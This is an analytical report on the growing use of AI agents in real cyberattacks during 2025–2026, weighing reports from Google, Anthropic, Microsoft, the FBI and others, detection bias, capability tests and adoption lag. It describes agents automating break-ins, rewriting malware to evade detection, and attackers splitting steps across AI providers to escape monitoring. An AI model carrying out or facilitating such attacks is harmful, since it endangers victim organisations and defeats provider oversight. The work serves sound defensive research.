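The reports may well understate adoption. GTIG found Recon and exploit_agent because both operators left servers open to the internet, which more careful operators presumably avoid. Others hide from AI companies by using stolen keys or open-weight models, and Mandiant sees only break-ins that victims notice.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, add that attackers already split the steps of an attack among several models and AI companies, so each company sees requests that may look harmless on their own. The researchers also expect agents to vary their behaviour and blend in with the legitimate agents that businesses now run on their networks. For all these reasons, more attackers are almost certainly using agents than anyone has reported.

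If investigators miss the same share of agent attacks every quarter, even nine out of ten, their reports will still correctly show how fast adoption grew. Investigators will underestimate growth only if attackers' ability to hide improves faster than investigators' ability to find them.

By November, investigators could also recognise ARTEX and several similar tools, which GTIG considered fairly noisy. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a more mixed view from Amazon executives, who said attackers can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

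Better detection can make attackers' use of agents appear to grow much faster than it does. Suppose agents take part in 5% of break-ins and investigators recognise a fifth of those cases, so they record agents in 1% of break-ins. If the true share then doubles to 10% and investigators learn to recognise 60% of the cases, they will record 6%, a sixfold increase. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether better detection or better hiding mattered more in 2026.

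### GTG-1002 came before Google's agent cases

In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents automated about 80–90% of the operation. The operation came six to ten months before the six-hour campaign, so at least one state group was well ahead of anything GTIG had seen.

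Anthropic had already published the GTG-1002 case when Google wrote in February that it had "not yet seen evidence" of such capabilities in the wild. Google's statement therefore makes sense only as a description of its own evidence. GTG-1002 used a competitor's model, so its activity could not appear in Gemini's records.

The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. If an agent takes a thousand small steps while a person makes ten decisions, the agent has done 99% of the work by number of steps, but the person may have chosen which organisations to attack and what to steal. The figure also doesn't measure success, and the group got into only a few of its targets.

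Agents also make mistakes, such as inventing results, that a figure for how much of the work was automated can hide. Mittelsteadt and colleagues attribute this to immature technology and think the problem is fading quickly. Their example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, programmes that pay for reports of software flaws received many AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. By 2026, according to curl's developers, the number of reports with confirmed flaws was higher than before AI, even though many reports were still AI-generated. This example is about finding flaws, so it is only indirect evidence of how reliably an agent can carry out a break-in.

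### What Anthropic saw from December 2025 to August 2026

In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out parts of the attack or coordinated them, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", which included spies, criminals and politically motivated hackers. This is one of the strongest public statements about how widely agents have spread. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers use agents.

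The cases show how much agents were doing before Google's November report. Some of the clearest examples come from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud in roughly three hours.

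In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) working alone tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. That success rate of at least one in three is much higher than the rate of under 5% that CrowdStrike confirmed for Vapor Panda. But the comparison is rough, because political parties and small media organisations may have weaker defences than foreign ministries.

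Two other cases make it harder to date the "firsts" in Google's reports. One involves GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. Its agents studied the software of network devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab, repeating this until an exploit worked. One workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of device at government organisations, but in a separate workflow. So GTIG may still have been right in September when it said it had seen no fully autonomous system find and exploit zero-days on real targets, although GTG-10007 came fairly close.

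In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal aimed an open-source attack framework at a target's web applications. According to Anthropic, agents looked for flaws and exploited them on live systems without human supervision. The same criminal later attacked about 30 AI companies over roughly four days. All of this happened by August 2026, so criminals had already let agents exploit flaws unattended before Google's November finding. That finding was new to GTIG because exploit_agent also worked out the flaws from software updates.

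Anthropic also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins it described, a person directed every step. An attack on carefully chosen targets can also do far more damage than one in which an agent breaks into a neglected website by itself. A Russian spy group automated much of its work and had agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it, but a person chose each target. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa.

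### Other companies' findings

Microsoft, the FBI and several security companies also found that attackers were moving to agents in the autumn. Microsoft named six groups that used ARTEX. Arghire reported on 20 October that at least three attackers had used Cairn to keep access to victims' systems or steal money. On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers using Cairn to break in "autonomously". Google's November report came after others had shown that attackers were using agents in real attacks.

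These findings are stronger evidence that more than one group used agents than that using them had become normal. The groups described by Microsoft and Arghire may overlap, so adding them would not give a reliable total. There is also no agreed count of active hacking groups to compare them with.

OpenAI's October report covered fake journalists and a fake think tank, so it doesn't help date the use of agents in break-ins. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in February 2026, researchers discovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had combined OpenAI's GPT models with Anthropic's Claude. Neither company could have seen the whole attack from its own records. The case shows that attackers were using AI in serious break-ins before Google's May report, though it's unclear how much the models did without help.

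### What the models could do at the time

Attackers can only hand over tasks that AI models are able to do, so tests of these models offer a useful comparison. Mittelsteadt and colleagues summarise tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In 2023, models could barely complete apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2026, the best models completed nearly all of those tasks and up to 73% of expert tasks, which previously required about ten years of experience.

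In April 2026, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated 32-step break-in without human help. An agent that could not retry failed steps would have to get each one right about 98% of the time to have an even chance of completing all 32. The institute stressed that its result applied only to small, weakly defended networks. Many real organisations have such networks, but a bank or a defence ministry should be much harder to attack.

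Models also improved quickly while Google was publishing its reports. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks.

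At that rate, task length would have grown almost sixfold in the 277 days between Google's February and November reports. A hacking group could have given its agents much more to do in November just by switching to a newer model. Agents can therefore perform more of an attack even if no new attackers start using them. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work, with nobody trying to detect the model or shut it out.

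Attackers who want privacy may have to wait longer for the same abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking tasks. If that gap applies to the April tests, open-weight models would have reached a similar level in October or November 2026. Many attackers didn't wait, and used DeepSeek's cheap models with ARTEX. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, its most advanced public models, so the attackers in its report also used less capable models than the best available.

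### How long attackers take to use a new capability

Attackers can start using a finished tool within weeks. The FBI says ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that attackers had been using it since at least August, a delay of between one day and two months. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, which would mean the first attackers took less than a month.

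The delay is harder to estimate when attackers first have to build something around a new model. One estimate runs from the UK institute's tests in April 2026 to exploit_agent's attacks on websites, which probably took place between mid-August and mid-November. That gives a delay of three and a half to seven and a half months. The comparison is imperfect because the institute also tested the ability to move through a network after breaking in, which nobody has shown exploit_agent had.

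GTG-1002 used agents in real break-ins about seven months before the institute found that models could complete a whole simulated one. The group's human operators could help when Claude got stuck, and the group needed to succeed against only a few of its 30 targets. So the first harmful use of a kind of model can easily come before that kind of model passes a test in which it must do everything alone.

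Some attackers probably use a new capability within six months of when a model that has it becomes available to them, and occasionally within weeks. There is a further delay before the public learns about it, which was between about six weeks and five and a half months for the Google cases with usable dates. Google's November report may therefore mostly reflect what attackers could do with models from the first half of 2026.

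This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only a few cases. Attackers may have started long before anyone caught them, which would make the true delay shorter. The models may also have had the necessary abilities before anyone tested for them, which would make it longer. The estimate also covers only the quickest attackers. Typical criminals could take years to follow them, or could follow as soon as they can download the next free framework.

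### Reasons to think the shift is overstated

Some security researchers have argued that descriptions of AI attacks exaggerate the AI's role. ESET called Gemini a relatively minor part of PROMPTSPY, and Unit 42 concluded in August that AI was changing how people write malware, not how it runs. Both were right to question the idea that malware had started to think for itself. But their criticism was about malware that calls a model, so it applies less well to attackers who run agents from their own servers. In November, Unit 42 itself reported that agents had broken into real organisations.

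A better objection is that the attacks were not very new. In Matthews, Hultquist says attackers were mostly targeting known problems. Anthropic found that none of its cases depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as they had for years. On this view, an organisation with good basic security has less to fear than talk of a new era suggests.

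Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of an attack. If a criminal expects to earn $500 from robbing a small business, but the attack takes $2,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, the business isn't worth robbing. If an agent can do the same work for $50, the criminal can make money even if the attack is no more sophisticated. Small organisations that relied on being unattractive targets would then have the most to worry about. The argument is convincing, but Anthropic gives only scattered financial figures. For example, one attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies it had also broken into and extorted. Such figures don't show what an attack cost with or without AI, so it is unclear how far costs have already fallen.

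Some of the systems also seem to have been immature. Markovic writes that the open-source frameworks can find and exploit "simple vulnerabilities". A comment in exploit_agent's settings describes it as a "pilot", so its operator may have regarded it as a trial. This fits the mistake of leaving the server open, and it is a reason not to assume that many criminals already had a similar system.

Sceptics have their strongest case when they question how many attackers use agents, because nobody has shown that most do. Their case is much weaker if they doubt that agents carried out large parts of real attacks, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all found this in 2025 or 2026, in attacks by different groups using different models.

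### How to measure the share

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that policymakers "lack an empirical basis" for judging the threat from AI agents used in attacks. Among other things, they propose building honeypots for agents. A honeypot is a decoy system that looks worth attacking and records what intruders do. The researchers also want current honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents.

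A large set of honeypots, or decoy systems, could provide the missing figure for the share of intruders that are AI agents. If 10,000 intruders entered the decoys in a quarter and 800 behaved like agents, the share would be 8%, and researchers could repeat the count three months later. The main difficulty is telling agents from people and ordinary scripts. Honeypots also mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet, so they would miss a spy interested in only one ministry.

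Google's Mandiant unit could produce a simpler figure from its existing work by publishing how many break-ins it investigated each quarter and in how many it found clear evidence of an agent, using the same definition every time. The figure would cover only organisations that called Mandiant and would miss agents that left no trace, but it would measure changes in adoption much better than four collections of notable cases.
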